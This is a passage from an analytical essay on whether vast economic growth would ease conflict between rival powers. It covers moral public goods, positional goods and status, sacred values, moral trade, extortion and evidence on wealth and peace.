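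In the paper's main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", the paper's term for something everyone values, such as civilizations of flourishing people. Everyone has linear values, and each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium. They don't care about anyone else's simulations.

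Suppose a million people each control one galaxy. Without an agreement, each person fills their galaxy with what they want most, copies of themselves, which they value at 1. They value a galaxy of consensium at only 0.001. But if everyone agrees to make consensium instead, there will be a million galaxies of it, which each person values at 1,000. That is a thousand times the value each would have gotten from copies of themselves.

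If N people each value their private good r times as much as the shared one, the agreement multiplies the value each gets by N ÷ r, so it is worth making only if N is larger than r. This makes it far less useful to a few large rivals than to a large group of people. Two powers that each control half the world would both have to value the shared good more than half as much as their private good, and even then they could at most double the value they get.

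The agreement also does not remove the temptation to take everything. Someone who seized all million galaxies could fill them with copies of themselves, which would be worth a million to that person. If failure is worth nothing, an owner with a 1% chance of success would expect 10,000 from trying, ten times what the agreement offers. The agreement raises the chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile from one in a million to one in a thousand. That is a large improvement when power is spread so widely that nobody has a real chance of taking over, but it would not restrain a state that thought it could win.

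The same reasoning can apply to mixed values. In another of the paper's calculations, ten billion people share $100 trillion equally. Their need for basic goods is satiable, and they value private simulations five billion times as much as consensium, the shared good. Without coordination, each person spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations. With coordination, each spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium. Under the paper's formula for what people value, this nearly doubles how well off each person is, even though they value consensium so little relative to simulations.

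The obvious difficulty is free-riding. In the million-person example, anyone who breaks the agreement loses 0.001 because there is one less galaxy of consensium, but gains 1 from a galaxy of simulations. Each person therefore does best by breaking the agreement while everyone else keeps it. Governments prevent this by taxing people, and Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think taxation is currently the best approach for moral public goods too. But no government can tax the United States and China, so this solution isn't available to rival powers.

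The paper considers voluntary contracts as a substitute. Under an assurance contract, people pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, one person can block the contract by refusing. If 90% is enough, each person may hope to be among the 10% who don't pay. In the paper's model, a thousand people who value the shared good 1% as much as their private one complete a 90% contract only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.001% as much, the contract almost never succeeds, though each would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900.

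Advanced technology might help with negotiation, but it could also create new ways to cheat. People who expect to have to contribute might alter their own minds so that they no longer care about the shared good. Nobody would then offer them the contract, so they would contribute nothing.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor see a possible solution to free-riding in a theory called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains enormous numbers of beings who reason in similar ways, one person's choice is evidence about what the others will choose. Someone who decides to free-ride should then expect the others to do the same, which removes the appeal of free-riding. The theory depends on disputed ideas about rational choice, and people who reject those ideas get no reason from it to contribute.

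The agreement also requires people to share some values. If their values diverged completely, there would be nothing they all wanted to make. Even where people share a goal, they may not spend more on it when coordination makes each dollar achieve more. Donors today rarely give more when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought, so people may spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goals, however large the gains from coordinating.

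The best coalition for someone may not include everyone. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor consider a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as consensium. This person gains ten times as much by joining a billion fellow nationalists as by joining all ten billion people, because the smaller coalition has a tenth of the members but funds something the nationalist values a hundred times as much. Cooperation would still turn private spending into shared spending, but only within each nation, and it could leave each nation with more to spend on competing with the others.

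## Does abundance help when people want to be ahead of others?

In the calculations so far, A has cared about how much A has but not about how much B has. Many people also want to have more than others, or want something that only one party can hold. Growth cannot supply these things, called positional goods, to everyone, because their supply is fixed or their worth depends on having more than others. If two rulers each want to be the richest person in the world, at least one will be disappointed even if wealth grows a thousandfold.

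### Three meanings of "positional"

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it clearly, and later writers have used it for different things. In *What is a positional good?*, the philosopher Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and without a loss of quality. Sometimes the limit is physical, as with Old Masters and coastline. Sometimes it is social, since a status symbol loses its point once everyone has one, and a beach is no longer "undiscovered" when enough people find it. Hirsch also counted leadership as a positional good, because he thought people enjoy it less when they share it.

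The economist Robert Frank uses "positional" for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind, such as a good suit or a large diamond. A stretch of shore with access to the sea is positional in Hirsch's sense but not in Frank's, because a swimmer can enjoy it without comparing it to anything. Both meanings apply to the top place in any ranking. *Priority and Position* gives the example of the opera singer Maria Callas, who has to move down the ranking before a rival can move up.

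The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call a good positional if its value to its owner depends on how much of it the owner has compared with others. Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence, which people use to compete for other things. The same campaign budget is worth more to a party if it is twice the opponent's than if it is half.

Tyssedal thinks this third meaning depends on Hirsch's. He imagines ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. Cutting everyone's education would not create a fourth job. Nor would raising it, as Hirsch had already seen. Similarly, if rival powers spend their wealth on trying to outdo each other, increasing both budgets a thousandfold would not change their relative positions.

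Technology can still loosen some of these limits. A new road relieves congestion, and rewilding creates more nature. Tyssedal points out that competition for a good is strictly zero-sum only if its supply is completely fixed, which Hirsch tended to overlook. Advanced AI could not give two people first place, but it might therefore make some positional goods much less scarce.

### Growth shifts demand to what it cannot supply

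Hirsch's account of growth is nearly the opposite of Drexler's. Once growth has met most people's need for food, clothing and shelter, people turn to positional goods, such as houses in quiet suburbs, land for leisure and leading jobs, which are too scarce for everyone to have. Hirsch agreed that people worry less about how the total is divided while growth is making everyone better off, but he expected disputes over its division to return as positional goods became what people mainly wanted. He also thought that the competition wastes effort, because when more people want the same jobs, they all study for longer and the same number succeed.

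*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a similar shift from AI. As machines drive the cost of many goods towards zero, the relative price of status, artificially scarce goods and human contact should rise. People already pay extra for live theatre and handmade goods because nobody can mass-produce them.

In the baseline model of *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation raises the rents on scarce assets only if it still frees up real resources after people respond to lower prices by buying more. Who benefits then depends partly on who owns the scarce assets. Rivals who expected this would have a reason to secure good land and other fixed assets beforehand, so the prospect of abundance could start some conflicts as well as prevent others.

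In *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026), Tyssedal argues that AI cannot end scarcity and considers what that means for AI risk. Hirsch's definition gives one reason to agree about scarcity, because more productive machines don't increase the supply of things that machines cannot make.

That doesn't mean rivals should fight over those things. Suppose A and B share a sacred mountain, and A would give up a tenth of its 0.5 units of wealth to have the mountain to itself. Under logarithmic utility, A would offer the same fraction however rich it was, so its offer would rise from 0.05 units today to 50 after a thousandfold expansion. If B feels the same way, the price B would accept rises just as fast, so growth doesn't make a sale any easier.

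Growth does give A much more to lose in a war over the mountain. If a failed attempt to seize it would forfeit the expansion, A should try only if the risk of failure is below about 1.5%. Abundance can therefore discourage a fight over something it cannot multiply. The restraint is weaker if A cares far more about the mountain. For example, the break-even risk is 25% if A would give up nine-tenths of its wealth for it.

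### How much do people care about being ahead?

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested this in a survey published in 1998. They gave twelve questions to 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. Respondents chose between having twice as much as others and having double that amount but less than everyone else. On income, 48% preferred the lower amount that put them ahead of others, according to Harvard Magazine.

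Both worlds were unequal, so a respondent who wanted equality could not choose it. Celse (2012), in *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, repeated the design with an extra option to separate a wish for equality from a wish for status. Most people wanted equality, and Celse concluded that the original result was an artefact of the design. If Celse is right, this helps Drexler's argument, because rivals who dislike inequality have another reason to accept an even split.

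A larger survey suggests that some people do care about rank. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany whether they would rather earn €3,000 a month while others earned €2,000, or €4,000 while others earned €6,000. About 33% chose the lower income, even though they could also say that they had no preference. People who often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose it, which supports reading the answers as a concern for relative standing. But this survey also offered no option in which everyone had the same amount. A child's IQ was the only one of the six things it covered for which more people chose to be ahead than to have more.

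Hypothetical choices may also be a poor guide to real ones. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that survey answers depend on the survey's design and on how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real rather than relative income.

*Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) measured the strength of the desire to be ahead of others with 4,934 people in the United States. Since people may be embarrassed to admit that they care about status, the main version asked them to predict what most others would choose and paid them for correct predictions. On average, the answers implied that people would give up 0.164% of their own income to lower the average income of their peers by 1%. Some participants would instead have paid to make their peers richer, perhaps because a richer society has better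 public services.

Bottan and colleagues estimate that the private satisfaction of being richer than others is at most about a fifth as important as being seen to be richer. Participants would give up 0.259% of their income for a 1% rise in what other people thought they earned.

None of these surveys asked governments how they would divide the world, and people who have spent their careers competing for high office may care about rank more than the average respondent does. Frank (2005) gives a reason to think that this concern is innate in everyone. Even in the worst early famines there was some food, and it went to those who had more than others. Natural selection would then have favoured people who cared about their relative position, and their descendants may still care about it when nobody is hungry.

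### Putting status into the calculation

A simple way to include status is to add a second term to logarithmic utility. A's outcome is then worth

ln(A's holding) + b × ln(A's share ÷ B's share)

where *b* is the weight that A gives to relative standing. An even split makes the second term zero. Taking 90% makes A's share nine times B's and adds b × ln 9, or about 2.2 × b. If a failed attempt returns both sides to the half unit they have now, the break-even risk becomes

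p = (ln 1.8 + b × ln 9) ÷ (ln(1.8 × g) + b × ln 9)

where *g* is again the growth factor.

| Growth of the total | No concern for status (b = 0) | b = 0.2 | b = 1 | b = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 72% | 87% | 94% |
| 10 times | 20% | 31% | 55% | 72% |
| 100 times | 11% | 18% | 38% | 56% |
| 1,000 times | 8% | 13% | 29% | 46% |

With b = 1, a thousandfold increase in the total lowers the break-even risk only to 29%. Growth still makes A more careful, but far more slowly, and the total would have to grow more than a hundred-trillionfold to lower the break-even risk to 8%. If A cared only about its lead, it would take any gamble on these terms, because failure would leave it level with B, as an even split would.

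Bottan and colleagues found an average that corresponds to a *b* of about 0.2, which raises the break-even risk at a thousandfold gain from 8% to 13%. A German respondent who chose the lower income must have a *b* of at least 0.35, which would raise the break-even risk to 17% or more. If these people are typical, concern for status weakens Drexler's argument but doesn't defeat it, though a leader with a *b* of 1 would be a much more serious problem for the argument.

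B's reaction changes too. If A takes 90% of the enlarged total, B has two hundred times what it has today, but only a ninth of what A has. With *b* = 1, B feels about twenty-two times richer. Above a *b* of about 2.4, B feels worse off than it does now, so the outcome is no longer a Pareto improvement by B's own standards.

This also makes B more likely to resist. Suppose both sides would lose the expansion if B's resistance failed. With b = 1, B needs only a 45% chance of forcing an even split to justify resisting, compared with 77% without status. A may therefore find a grab both more tempting and more dangerous. A may hold back if it expects the resistance, but if it underestimates how much B minds coming second, the two could easily end up in a fight that neither would have started over resources alone.

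The opposite happens if Celse is right that people mostly want equality. Suppose A dislikes being ahead as much as being behind. Once the weight on that dislike exceeds about 0.27, A would rather have half than 90%, even if taking 90% carried no risk.

All of this treats status as the size of the lead. *Positional Goods and the Size of Inequality* (2018) distinguishes ordinal positional goods, for which rank matters, from cardinal ones, for which the size of the gap matters. If A wanted only to come first, it could be content with 51%. B would then have 490 units instead of 500, a small loss if B doesn't care about rank. If both insist on first place, no division will satisfy both.

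### Can everyone keep their place?

Drexler replies that everyone can become rich while today's wealth ratios stay the same. Suppose A now has 80% of total wealth and B has 20%. If both become a thousand times richer, A is still four times as rich as B. The status term stays the same for each, so both gain however large *b* is. A rich country could therefore support the expansion without giving up its lead.

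This works best for the party that is already ahead. With b = 1, A's break-even risk for trying to raise its share from 80% to 90% is about 12%. B's break-even risk for trying to draw level is 25%, but it would be 12% if B didn't care about status. An agreement to preserve the present ranking is also unattractive to a country that expects to overtake its rival.

Drexler claims only that a vast increase in resources can soften status concerns "to some degree". That caution seems right, since growth doesn't make it more pleasant to be behind others.

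### Would it help to have many ladders?

A better remedy might be for rivals to care about different things. The Cato Institute has published a version of this argument about school cliques. Skaters, computer nerds and drama students can each think their own group is the best, so one group's pride doesn't have to come at another's expense. Something similar already happens when people in different countries grow up believing that theirs is the greatest. If being seen as successful matters more than being richer, as Bottan and colleagues found, each government may need to impress only its own audience.

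The two-actor example shows how much this might help. Suppose A and B split resources evenly and compete in science and in sport. A leads nine to one in science, and B leads by the same ratio in sport. If each puts 80% of its concern for status on the field it leads, both feel that they are ahead. With b = 1 and a thousandfold gain, A's break-even risk for trying to take 90% of all resources and lead in both fields is 15%, about half of what it was. The benefit disappears if both care equally about science and sport, because each side's lead in one field then cancels its lag in the other.

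*Polycentric status contests* (2026) argues that markets tend to create this kind of variety. Like Hirsch, it starts from the observation that zero-sum contests become more prominent as societies get richer. But its model predicts that markets will split the worst of these contests into competing hierarchies and turn the most damaging status competitions into more beneficial competitions for prestige. Governments often try to prop up a single hierarchy instead. This is encouraging for rivalry among people within a rich country, but less so for rivalry between states, where the competitors are governments.

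Even a contest over a single ranking may do some good. *Some status games are worth playing* describes an argument by the economist Roger Congleton that some contests for status are wasteful while others benefit people who aren't taking part. If two states competed to cure the most diseases, one would still lose, but its citizens would be healthier. The rivals would have to care about that kind of ranking, though, and a government that wants to rule its neighbour is unlikely to accept a lead in medicine instead.

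### Power over other people

Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". Some people want power for what it can get them, and abundance can give them those things without power over others. Others want it for safety, which is a separate reason to fight. People who want power for its own sake are the difficult case, because one person cannot rule another who remains independent.

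Suppose A values ruling over B as much as the entire thousandfold expansion, and would rule over B if it took 90% of the total. An even split would give A the expansion but no power over B. A's break-even risk is then about 52%, so A should try to take the 90% even if it is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

Abundance could supply some substitutes for power over other people. A person who enjoys giving orders might be satisfied with a large staff of obedient AI systems, but someone who wants other people, or one particular rival, to obey them would not be.

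Growth could even make that kind of power harder to get peacefully. In 1958 the economist Roy Harrod wrote about forms of wealth that only a minority can ever enjoy, including mansions and private parks that take many servants to run. Today a rich person can hire servants because other people need the wages. If everyone were a thousand times richer, far fewer people would take orders for money, and a ruler who still wanted human subjects would have more reason to use force.

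## What if one side objects to how the other lives?

People can also object to what happens in someone else's share of the world without wanting any of that share. A missionary faith may teach that everyone must believe. Someone who thinks it wrong to torture animals usually thinks it wrong everywhere. A person whose family died in a massacre may want the killers punished, however far away they now live.

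Dividing resources doesn't satisfy a side that objects to how the other lives. Half the world gives A plenty of room to build monasteries, but if A wants nobody anywhere to keep animals in cages, B can still fill the other half with cages, and growth lets B build more. Something like this has already happened. Meat consumption has risen enormously as the world has become richer, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year.

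### When growth leaves one side worse off

Suppose B follows a practice that A abhors, and does more of it in proportion to its wealth. A's outcome is then worth

ln(A's holding) − h × (B's holding ÷ 0.5)

B holds 0.5 units today, so *h* measures how bad A finds the practice at its present scale. If A would give up 1% of its present wealth to end the practice, *h* is about 0.01.

If the total grows by a factor of *g* and the two sides split it evenly, A gains ln(g) from its own wealth and loses h × (g − 1) because the practice has grown. The split is a Pareto improvement only if

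h < ln(g) ÷ (g − 1)

The limit on the right falls as growth rises, because each doubling of A's wealth adds the same amount of value, while each doubling of the practice doubles the harm. The table expresses this limit as the largest fraction of its present wealth that A could be willing to pay to end the practice and still gain from an even split. The last two columns show A's break-even risk for trying to take 90%, assuming success would end the practice everywhere and failure would return both sides to what they have now.

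| Growth of the total | Largest payment at which A still gains from an even split | Break-even risk, no objection | Break-even risk if A would pay 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| 10 times | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| 100 times | 4.5% | 11% | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 0.7% | 8% | 75% |

With 50% growth, only an extreme objection would make A worse off than it is today, but with thousandfold growth, A is worse off if it would pay just 1% of its present wealth to end the practice. In that case, A would do better to sabotage the expansion than to share it, even if it had no chance of winning a fight. A slightly milder objection still leaves A better off with a share, but the break-even risk rises to 75%.

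These figures assume that the practice keeps growing with B's wealth, which is often false. People can eat only so much meat, for example. If B's practice grew only tenfold, A would gain from a thousandfold expansion unless A would pay more than 54% of its present wealth to end the practice. Abundance could also end some practices altogether. Most people who buy eggs from caged hens don't buy them because of the cages, and would presumably switch to eggs from a kinder method if they cost no more.

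The effect of growth also depends on how A measures what it objects to. A religious group that cares about the proportion of people who believe loses nothing when both populations double, but one that sees every unbeliever as a separate tragedy is worse off. If A objects only to the practice existing at all, growth doesn't change the objection and gives A more to lose by fighting, as with the sacred mountain.

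A wish to punish is harder to accommodate. Suppose A values an outcome at ln(A's holding) − *c* × ln(B's holding), where *c* is the strength of A's wish to punish B. If *c* is 1, A gains nothing from growth that raises both holdings by the same proportion, and if *c* is higher, A would prefer that neither side grew. A also cannot pay B to accept punishment, because B would only accept a deal that left B better off.

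### Paying for restraint

If A objects to one of B's practices but not to B's happiness, a moral trade may be possible, and abundance can help finance it. Suppose A would give up 1% of its wealth to end the practice at its present scale, and B would give up 10% of its wealth to keep it. They can't make a deal today because A would offer at most 0.005 units and B would want about 0.056.

After a thousandfold expansion, each side has 500 units, and B would want about 56 units to stop the practice. A now faces a practice a thousand times as large and would pay far more than that. If A pays B's minimum price, the practice ends and A keeps 444 units. Without the deal, A would be as badly off as if it had lost 96% of its present wealth.

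A is at risk because B can ask for more than the least it would accept. A would rather hand over all but about 0.02 of its 500 units than live with the practice at its new scale, and doing so would leave A far poorer than it is today. So a party that strongly objects to what others do can be rich and still be in a very weak position.

### The prude and the lewd

The rivals could avoid this kind of bargaining if each side decided what happens at home. However, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that such a rule can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better.

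His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and a book that Prude considers pornographic. They rank the three possible outcomes as follows, from best to worst:

- Prude: nobody reads the book, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

Prude would rather suffer through the book than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy it, but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more.

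A liberal rule lets Lewd and Prude each decide whether to read the book themselves. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so the rule ranks Lewd reading it above nobody reading it. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so the rule ranks nobody reading it above Prude reading it. The rule therefore ranks Lewd reading the book above Prude reading it, yet both of them prefer the reverse. Sen's theorem is that no rule can respect both individual choice in such personal matters and unanimous preferences for every set of preferences people might have.

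A thousand extra copies of the book would not help, because neither person is short of anything. The difficulty is that each cares about what the other reads. Similarly, letting rival powers each live in their own way can produce a result that both think is worse than some arrangement in which they meddle with each other.

One reply is that Prude and Lewd can settle their conflict with a deal. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), they agree that Prude alone will read the book. But Prude would still rather not read it, so he has a reason to sign and then leave the book on the shelf, and someone would have to watch him read. A similar deal between states might require inspectors to check how people live in their own homes, which is a serious intrusion to accept for the sake of peace.

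Tolerance works better in this example, and only one of the two has to be tolerant. Suppose Prude decides that what Lewd reads is Lewd's business, and would now rather let Lewd read the book than read it himself. Then they no longer both prefer that Prude read it, which is the outcome the liberal rule ranks last.

However, growth can strain tolerance. Suppose A values leaving B alone as much as it would value doubling its own wealth, and would pay 1% of its present wealth to end B's practice. Once the practice has grown about seventyfold, A's objection outweighs its tolerance. Tolerance would last longer if A treated it as a rule to follow regardless of the amount of harm, though few people would apply such a rule to torture.

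### When offering money makes things worse

Payment works only if the other side will accept it, and many people hold values they refuse to trade for any material benefit, which psychologists call sacred values. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people with such values react to peace proposals. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

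All the participants opposed the compromises in question, but the researchers classed as moral absolutists only those who rejected any trade for peace, no matter how great the benefit to their people. About 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, and more than 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return, their claim to go back to former homes in Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both the right of return and Jerusalem.

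Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical deal, chosen at random. The first contained only the compromise and peace between two states. The second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side instead. The researchers ran two experiments in each group, including these:

| Group | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
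|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
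| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Material benefits made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal, but they made the other opponents less hostile, as an economist would expect.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half. Among the settlers, intense support for violence fell by about three-quarters. Among the refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about half. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so they seem to have mattered for their own sake.

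The deals were hypothetical, and the sums were tiny compared with a thousandfold expansion. A billion dollars a year was roughly $140 for each Israeli at the time. But the size of the offer can't fully explain the result, because another version that promised the settlers peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism also backfired.

In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) found a similar reaction in a later experiment on a different dispute. They recruited 1,997 Iranians online and asked most of them about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. About 14% held Iran's programme sacred. Adding either $40 billion for Iran or a threat of further sanctions made this group less likely to approve of the deal and more likely to expect public anger. Iran's nuclear programme is recent, so a value can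 become sacred without centuries of tradition.

When the researchers asked the remaining participants about nuclear weapons instead, 13% held the weapons sacred, but neither money nor threats backfired. People could treat some sacred values differently from others, or the result could be chance. Only 75 people in the weapons experiment held the value sacred, and the difference between the two experiments was not statistically clear. The sample was also unusual, as 83% were men and over 40% lived outside Iran.

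Whole populations can respond differently from their absolutists. *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), a joint poll by the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research and Tel Aviv University during the Gaza war, found that incentives raised support for a two-state peace package to a majority on both sides. An earlier poll in the series, Tel Aviv University's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2017), found that recognizing each side's national claims was among the most effective incentives for both. Material gains might therefore win a majority for a deal while making a violent minority more determined to stop it.

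Leaders sometimes react as the absolutists did. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) describes putting similar offers to Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas. When Atran's team added American aid to a deal that gave up the right of return, Abu Marzouk angrily replied, "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an Israeli apology for the events of 1948 would be important as a beginning, but not enough. Hamas leaders also indicated that they could accept the return of a token number of refugees, with financial compensation for others, if Israel sincerely acknowledged the harm. So leaders who are insulted by an offer of money in exchange for a right may accept money as part of an apology.

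Some researchers call such sacred values "pseudo-sacred" because people compromise on them when the stakes are high enough, for instance to save many lives. Atran answers that fighters in real wars give up their own lives, and sometimes their families, for these values. Both claims can be true of different people. Ginges and colleagues note that people can trade one sacred value for another. If so, rivals might accept an abundant future more readily as a way to save children from disease than as a reward for giving up holy land.

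The conclusion also depends on why people want the land. *Contested Ground* (2018) points out that a public may value territory for its strategic and material worth or for what it symbolizes, and that researchers find these motives hard to separate. Growth can supply substitutes for farmland and ports, but not for the place where a people believes its history began.

The political scientist Stephen Walt argues, much as Drexler does, that the two sides should leave their indivisible moral disputes alone and bargain over territory, resources and power, which they can divide. Atran disagrees, and thinks that addressing the moral dispute directly can make deals possible even on material issues. The experiments support Atran when a deal requires someone to give up a sacred claim. But postponement would let both sides keep their claims, which none of the deals described above offered. Hamas leaders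 treated a truce as a smaller step than peace when they told Atran that peace, and not merely a time-limited truce, might be possible. Postponing a dispute may therefore be easier for absolutists than settling it, particularly if each side first recognizes that the other's claim is sincere.

### Threats against what others care about

A party can also exploit what its rival cares about. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. She gets nothing from the cruelty itself, so this is worse for Bob than dealing with a neighbour who merely likes cheap meat. Bob would prefer a world without Alice, because the animals may suffer if he refuses, and if he gives in, Alice spends his resources on things he thinks worthless.

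Growth makes the threat more frightening. If Alice has 500 units, she can spend 1% of them on cruelty, which is ten times everything she owns today, and still have 495 left.

Refusing to pay would protect Bob if Alice knew in advance that he would never give in, since she would gain nothing by threatening him. But if she doubts his resolve, or has already committed herself to the threat, she may carry it out to protect her reputation.

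Threats that people carry out do the most damage according to views that weigh bad things heavily against good ones. Suppose x units spent on good things are worth x ÷ (x + 1) in total, which is always less than 1, and each unit spent on cruelty subtracts 0.1. If today's economy is one unit, spending 1% of it on cruelty subtracts only 0.001. In an economy of 1,000 units, the same 1% subtracts 1, which cancels all the good.

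This is a problem for the argument that satiable values make sharing easy. A person may need only a little to be satisfied and still think that each further act of cruelty makes things worse, without limit. If they instead subtracted 10 bad units from 990 good ones before applying the formula, the result would still be close to 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a mostly great future to be likely on a view that subtracts bads from goods first. They expect it to be unlikely on a view that counts the two separately, even if only a small but meaningful fraction of resources goes to carrying out threats.

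Extortion can ruin a party even if nobody carries out a threat. People with good moral views may be less willing to threaten others, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, so they could keep giving in to demands and lose most of what they have. MacAskill and Moorhouse haven't studied the subject closely, and little has been published on it, partly because researchers worry that discussing threats makes them more likely. The two still conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice.

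Rivals could agree to ban a short list of acts everywhere, beginning with threats of this kind. Most parties care about something an enemy could attack, so the ban on threats would protect nearly all of them. They would also give up little, because hardly anyone makes threats for their own sake. The list might also include torture and other cruelty that matters much more to those who object to it than to those who practise it.

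MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would be stable. A party that cares only about its own share might object, because it could threaten what others love and they could threaten only its property in return.

The list would also have to stay short. A majority could use the list to ban things it doesn't value but a minority values highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse count such bans among the ways to lose the best futures. If A and B could each add whatever they most disliked about the other, they would be back to fighting over how everyone should live. B would probably refuse to sign a list that included a practice it valued, so A would have to pay B to stop, persuade B that the practice was wrong, or put up with it.

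## Has growing wealth made conflicts milder?

Rivals might find it easier to put up with each other as they get richer. No society has become a thousand times richer within a few decades, but many have grown quickly, stagnated or suddenly come into money. Researchers have studied how such changes affected wars, tolerance, and people's beliefs about whether one group can gain only at another's expense.

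### Wars over territory and disputes over policy

In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), the political scientist Erik Gartzke compared pairs of countries between 1950 and 1992 to see which got into military disputes. He found that neighbours fought each other less as they became richer, but that rich countries were more likely to get into conflicts far from home.

Gartzke argues that conquest used to be profitable because most wealth came from land, minerals and the people who worked them, all of which an invader could take. A modern economy depends more on skills and finance, which are hard to seize, so buying a neighbour's goods is usually cheaper than occupying its land. But governments still care about each other's policies, such as which alliances they join, and a rich country can afford the ships and aircraft to intervene far away.

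If Gartzke is right, growth weakens the motive to take a rival's territory but does not remove disputes over the rival's policies. That supports Drexler on resources, but it is less encouraging about conflicts over values, which have more in common with disputes over policy than with disputes over territory.

Gartzke's most controversial claim was that economic factors also explain why democracies rarely fight each other. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* tests whether those factors were so much more common among pairs of democracies that they could account for the whole pattern. Only financial openness in the 1980s met that standard, and only with one of the two measures of democracy. If democracy itself keeps the peace, wealth may do less to prevent war between rivals such as the United States and China. Peace could also be the cause of wealth rather than its result,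 since countries that don't expect a war find it easier to attract investment and grow.

### Do people become more tolerant as they get richer?

The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that rising living standards make people more tolerant, more generous to the disadvantaged and more committed to democracy. People judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their past and with other people. When most people are living better than they used to, they worry less about how they compare with others and mind less if others catch up.

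Friedman supported this with the history of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. For example, the United States passed its main civil rights laws during the long boom after the Second World War. He thought whether living standards were rising mattered more than how high they were, so a rich country could become less tolerant if its growth stopped.

This offers some hope about people who would accept a lower income to stay ahead of others, as a third of respondents in the German survey said they would. They might care less about their rank while their lives were improving.

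The Great Depression is the main difficulty for Friedman's argument, as he recognized. American incomes collapsed in the 1930s, yet the country responded with the New Deal, which greatly expanded help for the poor and unemployed. It is also hard to separate the effects of growth from other causes with so few countries to compare. For example, the civil rights laws followed decades of campaigning by Black Americans as well as two decades of prosperity.

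The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used surveys instead. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he argued that people who grow up in security take it for granted and give more priority to freedom and self-expression. His best-known test asks people to choose the two most important of four goals:

- maintaining order
- fighting rising prices
- giving people more say in government
- protecting freedom of speech

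Western Europeans who grew up in the prosperous years after the war were more likely to choose the last two than those who grew up before it. Inglehart concluded that people largely keep the priorities they form when young, so a society's priorities change as one generation replaces another.

Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that the list mentions prices but not jobs. When inflation falls and unemployment rises, worried people have less reason to choose "fighting rising prices". The survey then counts some of them as having moved on from material concerns, even though they feel no more secure.

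Even if Inglehart is right, his finding counts against the idea that abundance helps rivals postpone conflicts over values. He expected politics in rich countries to shift from how to divide income to how people should live. Security could therefore make conflicts over resources milder while bringing on conflicts over values sooner.

### Who thinks that one group's gain is another's loss?

Rivals will see little point in cooperating on growth if they believe that whatever one side gains the other must lose. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) measured this belief in an online survey of about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements, one each about ethnic groups, income classes, citizens and non-citizens, and countries that trade with each other. The one about trade was that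 if one country makes more money, the other generally makes less.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1. The average was a little over 0.5. People with higher scores were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, and also to want tighter limits on immigration.

The survey also asked respondents to compare their household's income with other families' incomes at the time, on a five-point scale from "far below average" to "far above average", and to do the same for the households in which they, their father and their father's father had grown up. Each step up from the parents' household to the respondent's went with a score about 0.022 lower, or a tenth of the standard deviation. Steps up in earlier generations went with decreases of similar size. Moving down the scale made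 no clear difference.

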